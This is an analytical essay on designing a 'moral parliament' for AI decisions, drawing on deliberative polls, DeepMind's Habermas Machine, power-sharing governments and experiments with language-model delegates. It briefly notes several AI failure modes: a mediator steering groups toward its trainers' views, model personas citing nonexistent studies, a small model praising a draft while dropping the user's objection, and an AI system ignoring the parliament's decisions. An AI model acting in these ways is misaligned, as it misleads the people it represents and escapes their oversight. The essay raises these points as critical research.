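Some of that gap existed before the weekend. The control group was a third of a point more conservative on the same score, and its share of people with no education beyond high school was 11 percentage points higher. The researchers allowed for this by using the control group's votes to predict each participant's. The participants still favored Biden more than predicted, and the difference was mainly among those with moderate views. But this method can adjust only for what the survey measured, and people willing to spend a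 weekend in Dallas talking about politics may be unusual in other ways. The finding that the policy changes disappeared is easier to trust than the size of the voting gap.

Fishkin and colleagues don't think this reversal undermines the poll, because its aim is to learn what the public thinks when the arguments are fresh. The reversal is a bigger problem for a parliament that sets standing instructions. If its members discussed immigration for a weekend and an AI system then followed their Sunday opinions for a year, by the following July it would be acting on views many of them had given up. Using their everyday opinions instead would ignore the views they formed on the only occasion when they heard both sides.

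### A language model as mediator

A weekend like this is expensive, and a group that talks for three days may still not produce a proposal. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested whether software could draft one. Their system, built at Google DeepMind, is called the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that people reasoning together under ideal conditions will reach agreement. The experiments involved 5,734 people in the United Kingdom.

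Groups of about five considered questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. They never spoke to one another.

1. Each person wrote a short statement of opinion in private.
2. One language model drafted many possible group statements, and a second predicted how each member would rank them.
3. A voting rule combined the predicted rankings, and the group saw the leading drafts and ranked them for real.
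4. Each member criticized the winning draft in private.
5. The system wrote revised statements, the members ranked those, and each then chose between the original winner and the revised one.

The voting rule is clone independent, so near-copies of one draft can't split their supporters' votes. It also uses rankings, which don't require a common scale for people's preferences. An earlier version instead scored drafts by the group's total approval or by that of the most dissatisfied member. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, a later essay on the system, points out that such scoring does require a common scale and may reward people who exaggerate.

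To compare the system with human mediators, Tessler and colleagues formed 75 groups of six, with one member of each acting as mediator. The mediators received training and could earn a large bonus for statements that the group preferred. The other members preferred the machine's statement to the mediator's 56% of the time. The machine's statements were longer (about 126 words versus 105), but people still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers controlled for length.

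Outside judges found the machine's statements clearer and better at capturing the majority's view, but found no significant difference in whether the statements summarized everyone's opinions fairly or included the minority. So the machine did somewhat better than a briefly trained amateur. The experiment didn't include professional mediators, who could also have revised their drafts after hearing objections.

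The round of criticism had a larger effect. In three further sets of groups, people chose the revised statement over the original 64% to 68% of the time. To check that participants weren't just rewarding their own effort, the researchers ran another experiment in which some revised statements came from a system that hadn't seen the criticisms. Groups ranked the statements that used the criticisms higher.

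Opinions within groups also converged after the mediated rounds, mostly toward the majority's position. This didn't happen when people only read one another's opinions. The researchers repeated the main findings with a representative sample of the British public, and report that bias in the AI did not explain the shifts. However, all of this evidence comes from one team, and a system that can bring a group's opinions together could also steer the group toward a conclusion its trainers prefer.

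In a moral parliament, this system would come up with motions, a job that Bostrom left unassigned. Bargaining models assume that the compromise is already among the options, but real groups often have to invent it. A drafter that predicts what each member could accept might find options that no member would have proposed.

It would also have the chair's power over the agenda. Its drafts depend on the second model's guesses about each person, and according to the later essay, these guesses may be worse for people who write in nonstandard English. If so, those people's views would count for less before anyone had voted. The members rank the final drafts themselves, but they can only choose among the drafts they are shown.

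*Computation and Deliberation*, a blog post from Communications of the ACM, argues that AI should support the human relationships in democratic participation. Democrats and Republicans in Dallas grew warmer toward each other because they spent a weekend together in person, and participants who only exchange text with a machine have no such contact.

### When the result counts

Endorsing a statement in these groups did not commit anyone to anything. Five people could all approve a statement that young people deserve more of a say in politics and still split three to two on whether to let them vote. A parliament has to decide such questions, so it can't act on a statement that leaves them open.

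Deliberative polls intentionally don't end in a vote. An observer of one explains in Democracy Journal that no political authority is waiting for the participants' judgment. Fishkin and colleagues regard the lack of a vote as a strength, since people who don't have to reach a joint decision feel less pressure to conform. The evidence for deliberation is therefore strongest where members have nothing to win or lose by listening. If the cooperative's members knew that the evening's discussion would settle the menu for a year, some would come intending to get their way.

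Organizers sometimes use discussion to reach a shared result, such as a citizens' assembly's recommendation or a jury's verdict. The later essay on AI mediation reports that public consultation in the United States helped redesign the rules that decide who receives a donated kidney. Patients, doctors and advocates disagreed about how much to favor the young over the old and the urgent over those who had waited longest. The resulting formula weighs ten factors, and patients' groups and doctors praised it. This case is closer to a moral parliament than any of the experiments are, because people disagreed about values and lives were at stake. But the process took 20 years, and there is no way to tell how much of the agreement came from argument, bargaining or exhaustion.

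Stakes would also give people a reason to mislead a mediator. The Habermas Machine's first drafts weighted minority and majority views roughly in proportion to their numbers, but its revisions after the round of criticism gave minority views more than their share. Volunteers answering questions for an hour had no reason to exploit this, but members of a real parliament who noticed it could object to every draft, even ones they found acceptable, to gain influence.

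## The record of power-sharing states

Some countries already put rival communities into one government and guarantee each a part in decisions. Many did so because a civil war had just ended or looked likely, so the people involved have far more at stake than volunteers in a deliberation experiment.

From the late 1960s, the Dutch-born political scientist Arend Lijphart developed the theory of this kind of government, which he called consociational democracy. In countries such as the Netherlands, Catholics, Protestants and secular citizens had their own parties, schools and newspapers. Lijphart argued that democracy had lasted there because the communities' leaders cooperated. In 1977 he described four features of their cooperation, each of which has a rough counterpart in a moral parliament.

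| Lijphart's feature | In a state | In a moral parliament |
|---|---|---|
| Grand coalition | Leaders of every main community govern together | Every value system has delegates, who bargain before deciding |
| Proportionality | Communities get seats and public jobs according to their size | Weight |
| Mutual veto | A community can block decisions that threaten its vital interests | The rule that no deal may leave a party below its disagreement point |
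| Autonomy | Each community runs its own affairs, such as schools | Resource shares, where each theory spends its own part of the budget |

Bostrom's version has proportional seats and bargaining, but no veto or autonomy. Its blocs of delegates hold only votes, not the part of the government that a community holds in a grand coalition.

Adding vetoes can rule out every option. Kira's table marks every dish as wrong on at least one view, so if each view in the cooperative could veto a dish, none could be served.

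Wolff and Cordell's *Power Sharing* lists eight classic cases with a mixed record. Switzerland, Austria, the Netherlands and "so far" Belgium have had long periods of stable democracy, but Lebanon, Cyprus, Fiji and Malaysia have not.

### Northern Ireland: picking in turn and walking out

The Belfast Agreement of 1998 largely ended thirty years of violence between unionists, who want Northern Ireland to stay in the United Kingdom, and nationalists, who want a united Ireland. It created an elected Assembly and an Executive in which parties from both sides govern together.

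The parties take turns choosing ministries instead of negotiating over them. The D'Hondt rule, applied to ministries instead of seats, sets the order. The Assembly elected in 2022 filled the justice ministry by a separate vote and gave it to the Alliance Party, which is neither unionist nor nationalist. That counted as Alliance's first ministry. The parties chose the other seven as follows when the Executive formed in 2024.

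| Pick | Party | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sinn Féin (nationalist) | 27 ÷ 1 = 27 |
| 2 | Democratic Unionist Party, DUP | 25 ÷ 1 = 25 |
| 3 | Sinn Féin | 27 ÷ 2 = 13.5 |
| 4 | DUP | 25 ÷ 2 = 12.5 |
| 5 | Sinn Féin | 27 ÷ 3 = 9 (wins the tie on votes) |
| 6 | Ulster Unionist Party | 9 ÷ 1 = 9 |
| 7 | Alliance | 17 ÷ 2 = 8.5 |

The nationalist SDLP had eight seats, just missed a ministry and went into opposition. The parties pick departments in turn, so each gets the one it cares about most among those left, and nobody has to compare how much two parties want the same one. But ministers get their jobs through the formula and not from their colleagues, so they have little reason to coordinate.

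Vetoes have worked less well. Members of the Northern Ireland Assembly register as unionist, nationalist or other. Some decisions need cross-community consent, which means either a majority of both unionists and nationalists, or 60% of all votes, including at least 40% of each group.

| Registered as | Seats | Members needed to block |
|---|---|---|
| Unionist | 37 | 23 |
| Nationalist | 35 | 22 |
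| Other | 18 | Cannot block as a group |

Twenty-three unionists can stop a measure that the remaining 67 members support, but all 18 "others" together can't stop one that unionists and nationalists agree on. The "others" have grown a lot since 1998, but their votes count for less on the questions the agreement treats as most important.

Any 30 members could also demand cross-community consent for an ordinary vote by signing a "petition of concern." Members did so more than 100 times between 2011 and 2016. In 2015 a majority voted for same-sex marriage, but the DUP used a petition to block it, although the question had little to do with the conflict the veto was meant to manage. A 2022 law requires the 30 signatures to come from at least two parties.

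The power to walk out has done more damage. The largest unionist party and the largest nationalist party each name one of two joint leaders, the First Minister and deputy First Minister, and if either resigns, both lose office. The British government suspended the institutions four times between 2000 and 2002, and the last suspension continued until 2007. Sinn Féin brought the Executive down in January 2017 over a costly renewable-heating scheme, and it did not return for three years. The DUP brought it down in February 2022 over checks on goods arriving from Great Britain, and it did not return for two years. In all, Northern Ireland had no working Executive for about ten of the 25 years after December 1999.

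Both walkouts ended with concessions. The 2020 deal promised Irish-language legislation, which Sinn Féin had demanded, and the 2024 deal included changes to the trade rules the DUP opposed. Civil servants kept departments running in the meantime, so a party that walked out lost its own ministries but could blame the other side for the other consequences.

Northern Ireland's Executive returned in February 2024 with Sinn Féin's Michelle O'Neill as the first nationalist First Minister. The next Assembly election is due in May 2027.

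### Bosnia: offices for named peoples

Northern Ireland's ministries go to whichever parties win seats. Bosnia's constitution, adopted in 1995 to end its war, instead names the groups that share power. The presidency has three members, a Bosniak and a Croat elected in one half of the country and a Serb elected in the other. The upper house has five delegates from each people and can't meet unless at least three from each are present. Three of the 15 delegates can therefore halt all legislation by staying away if they belong to the same people.

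Dervo Sejdić, who is Roma, and Jakob Finci, who is Jewish, could not run for the presidency or sit in the upper house because they belonged to none of the three peoples. In December 2009 the European Court of Human Rights ruled in *Sejdić and Finci v. Bosnia and Herzegovina* that this was discrimination. The court accepted that the rules had helped to end a brutal war, but did not think this still justified excluding them entirely.

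Fifteen years after the judgment, Bosnia had not changed its constitution. An amendment needs the upper house's consent, and the three peoples who benefit from the rule hold every seat there. In June 2025 the court threw out a related complaint from a voter who said the rules limited whom he could vote for. Bosnia was due to hold its next general election in October 2026 under the same restrictions.

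Reserving a seat for a community also doesn't guarantee that the community chooses who fills it. Voters in the Bosniak and Croat half of Bosnia can vote for either a Bosniak or a Croat candidate, and Bosniaks are the larger group. Željko Komšić has won the Croat seat four times, largely with Bosniak votes, and the main Croat parties say he doesn't represent Croats. A moral parliament that reserved a seat for each value system would face the same question about who could speak for each one.

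### Lebanon: weights that nobody updates

Under an unwritten pact from 1943, Lebanon's president is a Maronite Christian, its prime minister a Sunni Muslim and its speaker of parliament a Shia Muslim. Christians originally had six seats in parliament for every five held by Muslims, a ratio based on a 1932 census. As the Muslim population grew, the shares became harder to defend. They were one of several causes of the civil war that began in 1975, along with armed Palestinian groups and the involvement of neighboring states.

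The 1989 Taif Agreement, which helped to end the war, changed the ratio to one to one and moved power from the president to the cabinet. Lebanon has not held another official census, because any result would give some community a reason to reopen the deal. Allocating weight by population requires a count that Lebanon's leaders have chosen to avoid.

Electing a president requires a quorum of two thirds of the 128 deputies, so 43 deputies can block an election by staying away. The office was vacant from May 2014 to October 2016 and again from October 2022 until January 2025, when parliament elected the army commander, Joseph Aoun. The three offices are still divided among the three communities in the same way.

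### Belgium and Switzerland: deadlock that costs less

Belgium's vetoes look just as obstructive on paper, but its language groups have used their power to suspend bills only a few times. Since 1970 the federal cabinet has had to include equal numbers of Dutch-speaking and French-speaking ministers, not counting the prime minister. Three quarters of either language group in parliament can also suspend a bill that they think would seriously damage relations between the communities, and the cabinet then has 30 days to propose a solution.

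Belgium took 541 days to form a federal cabinet after the 2010 election and almost eight months after the June 2024 election. But its regions and language communities run their own schools, transport and much else, and they kept doing so while the federal parties argued. This autonomy reduces the harm when the federal parties can't agree. The Brussels region is harder to govern, because its cabinet needs support from both language groups and neither can go its own way. It went more than 500 days without a new government after the 2024 election.

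Switzerland shares power mostly by custom. Since 1959 its four largest parties have divided the seven cabinet seats according to an informal "magic formula," which they adjusted in 2003 after the Swiss People's Party had outgrown the others. The presidency rotates every year. The parties have a strong reason to include their rivals, because a large party outside the government could repeatedly collect the 50,000 signatures needed to force a referendum on a new law. This threat encourages compromise before the vote instead of bringing the government down afterward.

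### What happens across many countries

These cases differ in so many ways that a different selection could support almost any conclusion, so several researchers have compared large numbers of countries.

*Stable Democracy and Good Governance in Divided Societies* (Norris 2005) compared 191 states, only 13 of which combined proportional elections with federalism. Proportional elections were associated with better scores on some measures of good governance, but federalism was not associated with better scores on any. Norris concluded that investing in basic human development was a more reliable route to stable democracy than constitutional design.

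Her later book, *Driving Democracy* (2008), used data on all countries since the early 1970s to examine electoral systems, parliamentary and presidential government, federalism and the mass media. Almost all its measures of power-sharing were associated with higher levels of democracy, this time including federalism. But Graham, Miller and Strøm (2017), in *Safeguarding Democracy*, point out that the book measures institutions and democracy at the same time. The association may exist because democracies are more likely to adopt power-sharing.

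Graham and colleagues instead asked whether a democracy's institutions predicted its survival five years later. They built three indexes from 19 indicators. Inclusive institutions guarantee groups a place in central government, through reserved offices, mandatory coalitions or vetoes. Dispersive institutions give power to regions. Constraining institutions limit what those in power can do, for example through independent courts and protection of religious freedom.

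Among all democracies between 1975 and 2015, only constraining institutions had a significant effect on democratic survival. An average democracy had a 95.1% chance of surviving five years. Raising the constraining index by one standard deviation increased that chance to 97.5%, which roughly halved the risk of breakdown.

The results differed for democracies within ten years of a civil war. The next table shows how much the chance of survival changed when a country moved from a low score (the 10th percentile) to a high one (the 90th).

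| Type of institution | Change in the chance of surviving five years after a civil war |
|---|---|
| Constraining | +20.9% |
| Inclusive | +8.3% |
| Dispersive | −19.7% |

Inclusive institutions therefore seem to help where groups have recently fought each other. In one further test, which also counted countries with ongoing wars as conflict cases, these institutions reduced democratic survival everywhere else. Graham and colleagues suggest that guarantees reassure leaders who fear for their safety, but make governments less accountable to voters once that fear has faded.

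Regional power may be riskier after a war because it gives regional leaders money, police and a separate following. The political scientist Philip Roeder counted eleven federations organized along ethnic lines, of which only four were still united in 2005. Belgium's experience suggests that the risk depends on whether the regions have fought each other.

These postwar figures come from only 31 periods of democracy. The constraining index is also an odd measure to use when designing a parliament of communities, because one of its eight indicators is a ban on ethnic parties.

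The pattern for peace is similar to the one for democracy. *Power Sharing, Protection, and Peace* (Gates, Graham and colleagues, 2016) uses the same three types and finds that only constraining institutions reliably made civil war less likely.

*Power-sharing* (Bormann, Cederman and colleagues, 2019) separates the rules on paper from what governments did. It covers 4,104 country-years from 1975 to 2009 in countries where ethnicity mattered in politics. Each extra point on an index of inclusive rules, which ran from about 0 to 7, added nine percentage points to the share of ethnic groups represented in a shared government.

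Including more groups in government had no clear effect on the total risk of ethnic civil war, because it made rebellions by excluded groups less likely but fighting between groups inside the government more likely. The study's estimates imply that, in a country at average risk, bringing another tenth of its groups into government would cut the yearly risk of a rebellion by excluded groups from about 0.85% to 0.72% and raise the risk of infighting from about 0.37% to 0.51%. The infighting estimate is uncertain because it rests on just 15 conflicts. The study's examples of infighting include Lebanon in 1975.

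The rules had little effect on conflict except through practice, and governments often don't carry out what they sign. Bormann and colleagues cite research by Anna Jarstad and Desirée Nilsson, who found that parties to peace agreements implemented about 75% of the promises to share political office, 55% of those about territory and 34.5% of those about the army.

A later book by Lars-Erik Cederman, Simon Hug and Julian Wucherpfennig also concentrates on practice and reaches a more favorable conclusion. The political scientist Gent writes that it provides "a good deal of evidence" that sharing power in government and between territories makes civil war less likely. According to the book, sharing power does this by reducing grievances and building confidence.

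### Why the comparisons are hard to trust

Strøm, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Inclusion, Dispersion, and Constraint*, find that inclusive power-sharing institutions are common in states that have recently had a conflict. These states are more likely than others to have another war whatever their constitutions, so simply comparing states with and without power-sharing makes it look worse than it is.

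The bias can also make power-sharing look more effective than it is. Swiss parties may share power because they already get along, in which case their good relations explain both the coalition and the peace.

Studying only countries that have had wars doesn't solve the problem, because hardly any peace settlements lack power-sharing, which leaves little to compare. Caroline Hartzell and Matthew Hoddie found that 37 of the 38 negotiated settlements that ended civil wars between 1945 and 1998 included some form of it.

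The five-year gap makes it less likely that a democracy's approaching collapse explains its institutions. Graham and colleagues also control for wealth, ethnic divisions and past breakdowns. They use colonial history and geography to predict which institutions a country would have, and test whether the predicted institutions are associated with democratic survival. This test works only if colonial history affects survival through those institutions alone, which is doubtful, since colonial rule also shaped countries' borders, schools and economies.

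Bormann and colleagues argue that the bias probably leads them to underestimate the benefit of power-sharing, because governments tend to share power when tensions are already high. They also tested the opposite order, in which practices lead to rules and the rules then affect conflict. Practices still had an effect, but almost none of it came through the rules. A country that copied the Swiss formula without the Swiss parties' willingness to cooperate might therefore gain very little.

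### Does power-sharing reward the wrong people?

Donald Horowitz, an American scholar of ethnic conflict, is the best-known critic of consociational theory. He argues that guaranteed places in government give politicians no reason to seek support outside their own community. A party wins its share by convincing its own voters that it will defend them most fiercely, so extreme parties displace moderate ones. Their leaders then share a government in which each can block the others. Because the system hands out power by community, it also gives people a reason to keep identifying with their own.

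Northern Ireland fits much of this. In 2003 the DUP and Sinn Féin overtook the more moderate unionist and nationalist parties that had led the negotiations for the Good Friday Agreement. A 2006 change gave the post of First Minister to the largest party, so unionists could urge voters to back the DUP just to keep Sinn Féin out of the job.

Graham and colleagues accept some of these criticisms. They describe rigid and inefficient government in Cyprus in the early 1960s and in Lebanon between 1943 and 1975, and cite Horowitz among those who think inclusive institutions can harden ethnic boundaries.

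Horowitz prefers voting systems that force politicians to appeal across communities. If voters rank the candidates and a winner needs a majority, candidates may need second preferences from voters in the other community, so they have a reason not to insult it. Fiji adopted such a system in its 1997 constitution, which, as Bormann and colleagues note, also required a multiparty cabinet. Armed nationalists overthrew the government in 2000. Because Fiji had tried both remedies at once, the result is weak evidence for either side of the debate.

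Lijphart replied that in a deeply divided country the realistic alternative to power-sharing is a majority that governs alone, and that no minority will accept this for long. He also came to favor systems in which groups define themselves. Under proportional elections, people can vote for a party based on religion, class or no group identity at all, and each party wins seats in proportion to its votes.

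John McGarry and Brendan O'Leary, who defend power-sharing in Northern Ireland, extended this reply by distinguishing two kinds of consociation. A corporate consociation, such as Bosnia's, names the groups in advance, while a liberal one gives power to whichever parties the voters choose. They think Horowitz's complaint about frozen identities is fair when applied to corporate consociations but not to liberal ones. They have criticized Northern Ireland's registration of members as unionist or nationalist, and praised its method of choosing ministers, which ignores those labels.

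They also deny that power-sharing inevitably rewards extremists. The DUP and Sinn Féin became the largest parties partly by moderating, and they governed together for almost ten years from 2007. This is a good answer to the claim that such parties can't cooperate, but a less convincing answer to the problem of deadlock, because Northern Ireland had no Executive for five of the next seven years.

### What a designer can take from this

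Picking in turn is the easiest device to borrow. If the town's blocs took turns choosing which of the year's ten decisions to control, the valley's residents could choose the reservoir. A rule that only counts approvals wouldn't let them do this. Under D'Hondt, their 30 votes would give them the first pick if the other 70 voters were split into blocs smaller than theirs. If those 70 formed a single bloc, the residents would pick third, and would keep their homes only if the larger bloc cared more about two other decisions.

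The advice on vetoes is to limit what each one can block. Belgium's veto suspends a single bill for 30 days, while Northern Ireland's joint leadership lets one party shut down the whole government. A designer can also prevent delegates from blocking decisions by staying away, for example by counting absent delegates as voting for what they last supported. Vetoes are safer when the outcome of failed talks is tolerable, but parties then have less reason to agree, as in Belgium's cabinet negotiations.

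Where seats represent people, Bosnia and Lebanon are strong arguments against writing the groups or their shares into the rules, because the communities that benefit can usually block a correction. If people choose their own blocs each time they vote, as McGarry and O'Leary prefer, they can leave one without anyone's permission.

The best-supported statistical finding is that constraints help, which suggests keeping some questions away from the delegates altogether. But the constraints in these studies mainly restrain presidents and generals, and imaginary delegates can't stage a coup or arrest their rivals. If an AI system carries out the parliament's decisions, the system and the company that runs it could ignore those decisions, so independent checks would have to restrain both.

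The record is a much weaker guide to how delegates would bargain. The DUP could walk out because its voters rewarded it for standing firm, and Lebanese factions could fight because they had militias. The delegates in Kira's head have no voters, careers or weapons, so they may avoid these failures. But some of the successes happened because politicians feared losing office or returning to war, and Kira's delegates have nothing to fear unless she chooses a disagreement point that would be bad for them.

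## Experiments with language models as delegates

Kira has to guess what her imaginary delegates would agree to. Language models can write proposals, answer objections and vote, so researchers have begun using them as delegates to test parts of a moral parliament. They have tried two kinds of delegate. One represents a moral theory, such as utilitarianism, and anyone who knows the theory can check its work. The other, called a digital representative, acts for a particular person, who may object to what it does on her behalf.

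### Delegates for moral theories

*Automated Parliaments* (Ouwerx, Forster and Ragoler, 2023) turned Newberry and Ord's report into an early design. The design's delegates represent utilitarianism, deontology (the view that some acts are wrong whatever their results) and virtue ethics (the view that we should act as a person of good character would). Each delegate consists of three models. A generator writes an answer, a modifier edits the other delegates' answers, and an evaluator scores answers from 0 to 1 by how well they fit the delegate's theory.

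In their example, people stranded on a desert island must share a small supply of food. The deontological delegate proposes equal shares. The utilitarian delegate changes this to shares based on how many calories each person says they need, and the virtue delegate adds that nobody should lie about their needs. The delegates revise the other two proposals in the same way. Each final answer then gets a total score, weighted by credence, and the highest-scoring answer is chosen.

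Editing lets delegates invent compromises. In training, a modifier would earn a bonus for a winning answer only if the answer also fitted its own theory, which guards against modifiers that win by pleasing everyone else.

Ouwerx and colleagues write that the delegates believe proportional chances voting will decide the matter, but the paper's detailed procedure contains no vote. It adds up credence-weighted scores on a fixed range, much as normalized MEC does.

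The experiments tested only the scoring. The 2023 versions of Claude, Bard and ChatGPT received 40 answers that people had scored under each theory, then scored 20 more. Their total squared error was 35% to 72% lower than when they had no examples and gave each answer one overall moral score. This result was almost inevitable. For the answer that lying is wrong even if it hurts nobody, the target scores were 1 for deontology, 0.1 for utilitarianism and 0.8 for virtue ethics, and no single number is close to all three. Even with examples, the scores were typically off by about 0.22 to 0.25.

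ADEPT, which its designer describes in the Uehiro Oxford Institute's *Press Replay on Ethics*, does hold a debate and a vote. Each panel has six personas, which are models with written instructions about their moral commitments, the questions they tend to ask and their reading lists. They make opening statements, rebut one another and cast secret ballots. The designer asked two panels how a hospital should allocate ventilators when it has too few for its COVID patients. These three policies received votes:

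- Reassign: give ventilators to the patients most likely to survive, check every 48 hours, and move a ventilator if its user's prospects collapse.
- Tie-break lottery: rank patients by their chance of survival, and break ties with a lottery that slightly favors deprived areas and health workers.
- No withdrawal: allocate once by chance of survival, and take a ventilator away only if treatment becomes futile.

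| Persona | Vote in the first panel | Vote in the second panel |
|---|---|---|
| Disability-rights advocate | Tie-break lottery | Tie-break lottery |
| Virtue ethicist | Tie-break lottery | No withdrawal |
| Intensive-care nurse | Reassign | Tie-break lottery |
| Consequentialist | Reassign | Tie-break lottery |
| Catholic bioethicist | Tie-break lottery | not on the panel |
| Care ethicist | Tie-break lottery | not on the panel |
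| Legal adviser | not on the panel | Tie-break lottery |
| Kantian | not on the panel | No withdrawal |

The lottery won 4–2 both times, but three of the four personas who sat on both panels changed their votes. The nurse switched after the legal adviser argued that reassigning ventilators might break the law. The consequentialist switched after considering the harm from lawsuits, staff distress and lost public trust.

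The designer concludes that changing who is on a panel can change how everyone else on it reasons. That is plausible, but the post describes only one debate for each panel, and the same six personas might have voted differently in a second debate. The personas also sometimes cited studies that don't exist, and a legal adviser's invented court ruling might have persuaded the nurse as easily as a real one.

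ADEPT also differs considerably from a moral parliament. Each persona has one vote, so consequentialism gets a sixth of the votes even for someone with 40% credence in it. The personas can't trade votes or amend the policies, though the designer hopes to add bargaining. The designer also suggests that people check whether the personas represent their views properly, which would help most with views the designer doesn't share.

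### Delegates for particular people

In *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) propose that a digital representative is good if the group's procedure leads to equally good outcomes, on average, whether the person or the representative takes part. They argue that testing whether the representative says what the person would have said is too strict, because two differently worded objections can have the same effect on a decision, and too lenient, because small differences can grow as a discussion goes on.

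To measure this, they compare the expected value of a decision procedure's outcome when the real people take part with the expected value when their representatives do. They repeat this for every procedure and every way of valuing outcomes under consideration. The largest difference shows how badly the representatives can fail.

Jarrett and colleagues tried the idea on records from the Habermas Machine, which drafts statements for a group and revises them in response to criticism. The records covered 1,662 discussions among 2,290 people in the United Kingdom. The researchers replaced only the step in which people criticize the first draft. They trained two language models, with 1 billion and 30 billion parameters, on criticisms by 1,828 people. The models then wrote criticisms on behalf of the other 462 people, on questions that weren't in the training data. For each person, the models were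 given that person's opinion on the question and sometimes other information about them.

In one case, a participant supported a wealth tax but worried that a severe one would drive rich people out of the country. The larger trained model agreed with the draft and gave the same warning. The smaller one also agreed, but it left out the participant's only objection and praised the draft for capturing the nuances of the issue.

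The Habermas Machine then revised the drafts in response to the models' criticisms. People's predicted approval of the final statement fell little or not at all with trained representatives, even when models replaced the whole group, but fell significantly with untrained ones. Another model made these predictions, and nobody asked the participants whether they approved of the statement.

A more basic problem with judging representatives by outcomes is that bad ones can look good when the procedure ignores the person they represent. When a model replaced only one person, an automated judge rated the final statements about equally close to the originals whichever model had written the criticism. Jarrett and colleagues think this is because the Habermas Machine tends to disregard criticisms that differ from the rest.

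Suppose 60 members of the cooperative want curry, 40 want pie, and the majority decides. A representative that votes for pie on behalf of a curry lover doesn't change the outcome, so by this test it has represented her perfectly. The formal definition avoids this problem by looking for the largest difference across many procedures, but the experiment used only one. A real lottery, in which one randomly drawn vote decides, would reveal the error, because the mistaken vote would make pie one percentage point more likely.

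Jarrett and colleagues intend their representatives as a cheap way to test decision procedures before real people use them. They say real people must then evaluate the results, and they don't recommend letting the representatives make decisions.

### Who gains by sending a representative

A representative can act only on the information it has, and giving it more takes effort. Chen, Huang and Luo (2025), in *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, use game theory to study how much people would reveal about their preferences to an AI that represents them. In their model, Alice and Bob each have a preferred position on a line, and the AI starts from a default guess based on what people in general want. If the default is 0 and Alice wants 3 but reveals two thirds of her preference, her representative asks for 2. The group's decision is the average of what the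 two representatives ask for.

Each person's loss is the square of the distance between the decision and their own position. They also face a penalty that grows at an increasing rate with how much they reveal. The penalty formula from the paper's simulations gives these results for three invented cases.

| Alice wants | Bob wants | Alice reveals | Bob reveals | Decision by representatives | Decision in person |
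|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −3 | 89% | 89% | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 67% | 67% | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 1 | 81% | 0% | 1.2 | 2 |

When Alice and Bob want opposite things, each reveals a lot to keep the other from moving the decision away from their own preference. Their representatives are wrong by the same amount in opposite directions, so the decision is the same as if Alice and Bob had decided in person. When they want the same thing, each leaves some of the work to the other, and the decision is 2 although both wanted 3.

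In the third case, Bob tells his representative nothing and gets almost exactly what he wants, because the AI's default is close to his view and also pulls Alice's representative toward it. Alice does all the work and gets a worse decision than if she had attended herself.

Representatives save the group effort overall if attending in person takes enough effort. In the first two cases, the effort of attending would have to exceed about 2.2 and 2.1 per person respectively, roughly each person's loss from a decision 1.5 away from their preferred position. Chen and colleagues find that more capable AI lowers this threshold because people can convey their preferences with less effort.

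If the AI starts from the average person, which seems realistic, equal seats wouldn't give members equal influence in a parliament that worked this way. The AI would represent members with common views well without any effort on their part, while members with unusual views would have to explain themselves at length and would still be represented as more ordinary than they are.

The model is less realistic in assuming that people choose how much to reveal but never lie, since averaging rewards exaggeration. In the third case, if Bob attended in person and honestly asked for 1, Alice could get exactly 3 by claiming to want 5.

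### How closely models match people's moral judgments

Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, measured whether models reproduce the way people divide over moral questions. They took 1,618 dilemmas from the Reddit forum where users ask whether they behaved badly, along with about 32 readers' judgments of each. They rewrote the dilemmas to make the models less likely to recognize them. Ten models then judged each dilemma as many times as the readers had, and the researchers compared how often readers and models found the behavior acceptable.

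On average, the percentages differed by about 25 points for the best models, which were OpenAI's, and 28 points for Anthropic's. The models did well when nearly all readers agreed, but when readers were almost evenly split, the gap for OpenAI's models rose to about 34 points. They tended to give the same answer nearly every time, usually that the behavior was acceptable. A parliament of such delegates would report a consensus on the contested questions that people most need it to settle.

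The models' reasons also varied less than people's. The models' ten most-mentioned values accounted for 81.6% of their value mentions, while people's top ten accounted for 35.2%. Autonomy alone made up 22.3% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of people's.

This could be a problem even for delegates with different instructions. If one model plays both the Kantian and the utilitarian, the two delegates may reason similarly under different labels. Using models from several companies helps a little. A mixed panel reduced the average gap to 22 points, but the gap was still about 30 points on the most divisive dilemmas. The companies train their models on much of the same text, so the gap may be hard to close by adding more models.

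Telling a model the age and gender of the person it should answer as didn't improve its match with human judgments. Russo and colleagues had more success giving models sets of values sampled from those that people had cited in dilemmas on the same topic. They report that this improved the match by 64.3%, but the method requires collecting many people's reasons first.

The readers were users of one forum, so they don't represent the public. The study also compares crowds, and a model can match a crowd while misrepresenting everyone in it. If ten members of the cooperative split five to five, and each member's representative voted the opposite way, the split would be the same.

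There is less evidence about how well models represent individuals. Jarrett and colleagues cite research showing that models given only demographic information can capture a large group's overall opinion but are less reliable for smaller groups. Chen and colleagues cite work suggesting that richer material, such as someone's social media history or a personality test, makes a representative more accurate. Using such material would give the parliament a lot of private information, and it might be least accurate for the people with the most to fear from disclosure.

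### What debate does to a group of models

Newberry and Ord's delegates talk before they vote, and when the delegates are language models, the rules for that conversation can determine the outcome. In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) had three models debate the 1,000 dilemmas from the same forum that readers disagreed about most. The models, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, had up to four rounds to agree on who was at fault.

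In one version, two models answered at the same time, read each other's answers and then answered again. The next table shows how often each model changed its verdict.

| Pair | First model changed | Second model changed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude and GPT-4.1 | 28.2% | 3.1% |
| Claude and Gemini | 34.1% | 33.3% |
| GPT-4.1 and Gemini | 0.6% | 41.2% |

GPT-4.1 rarely changed its verdict. But in another version of the experiment, where the models took turns, it conformed the most of the three. It agreed at once in nearly 90% of dilemmas when Claude spoke first, while Claude agreed at once in only 40% when GPT-4.1 spoke first. Their first verdicts matched 66% of the time when neither could see the other's.

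Sachdeva and van Nuenen estimated that hearing a verdict earlier in the same round multiplied GPT-4.1's odds of giving it too by about 9 and Gemini's by about 5, and made almost no difference to Claude's. It halved the odds for DeepSeek-V3.2, which they tested separately. Instructing the models to care more about consensus made them change their verdicts more often, but they didn't agree more often, and GPT-4.1 was still the least flexible.

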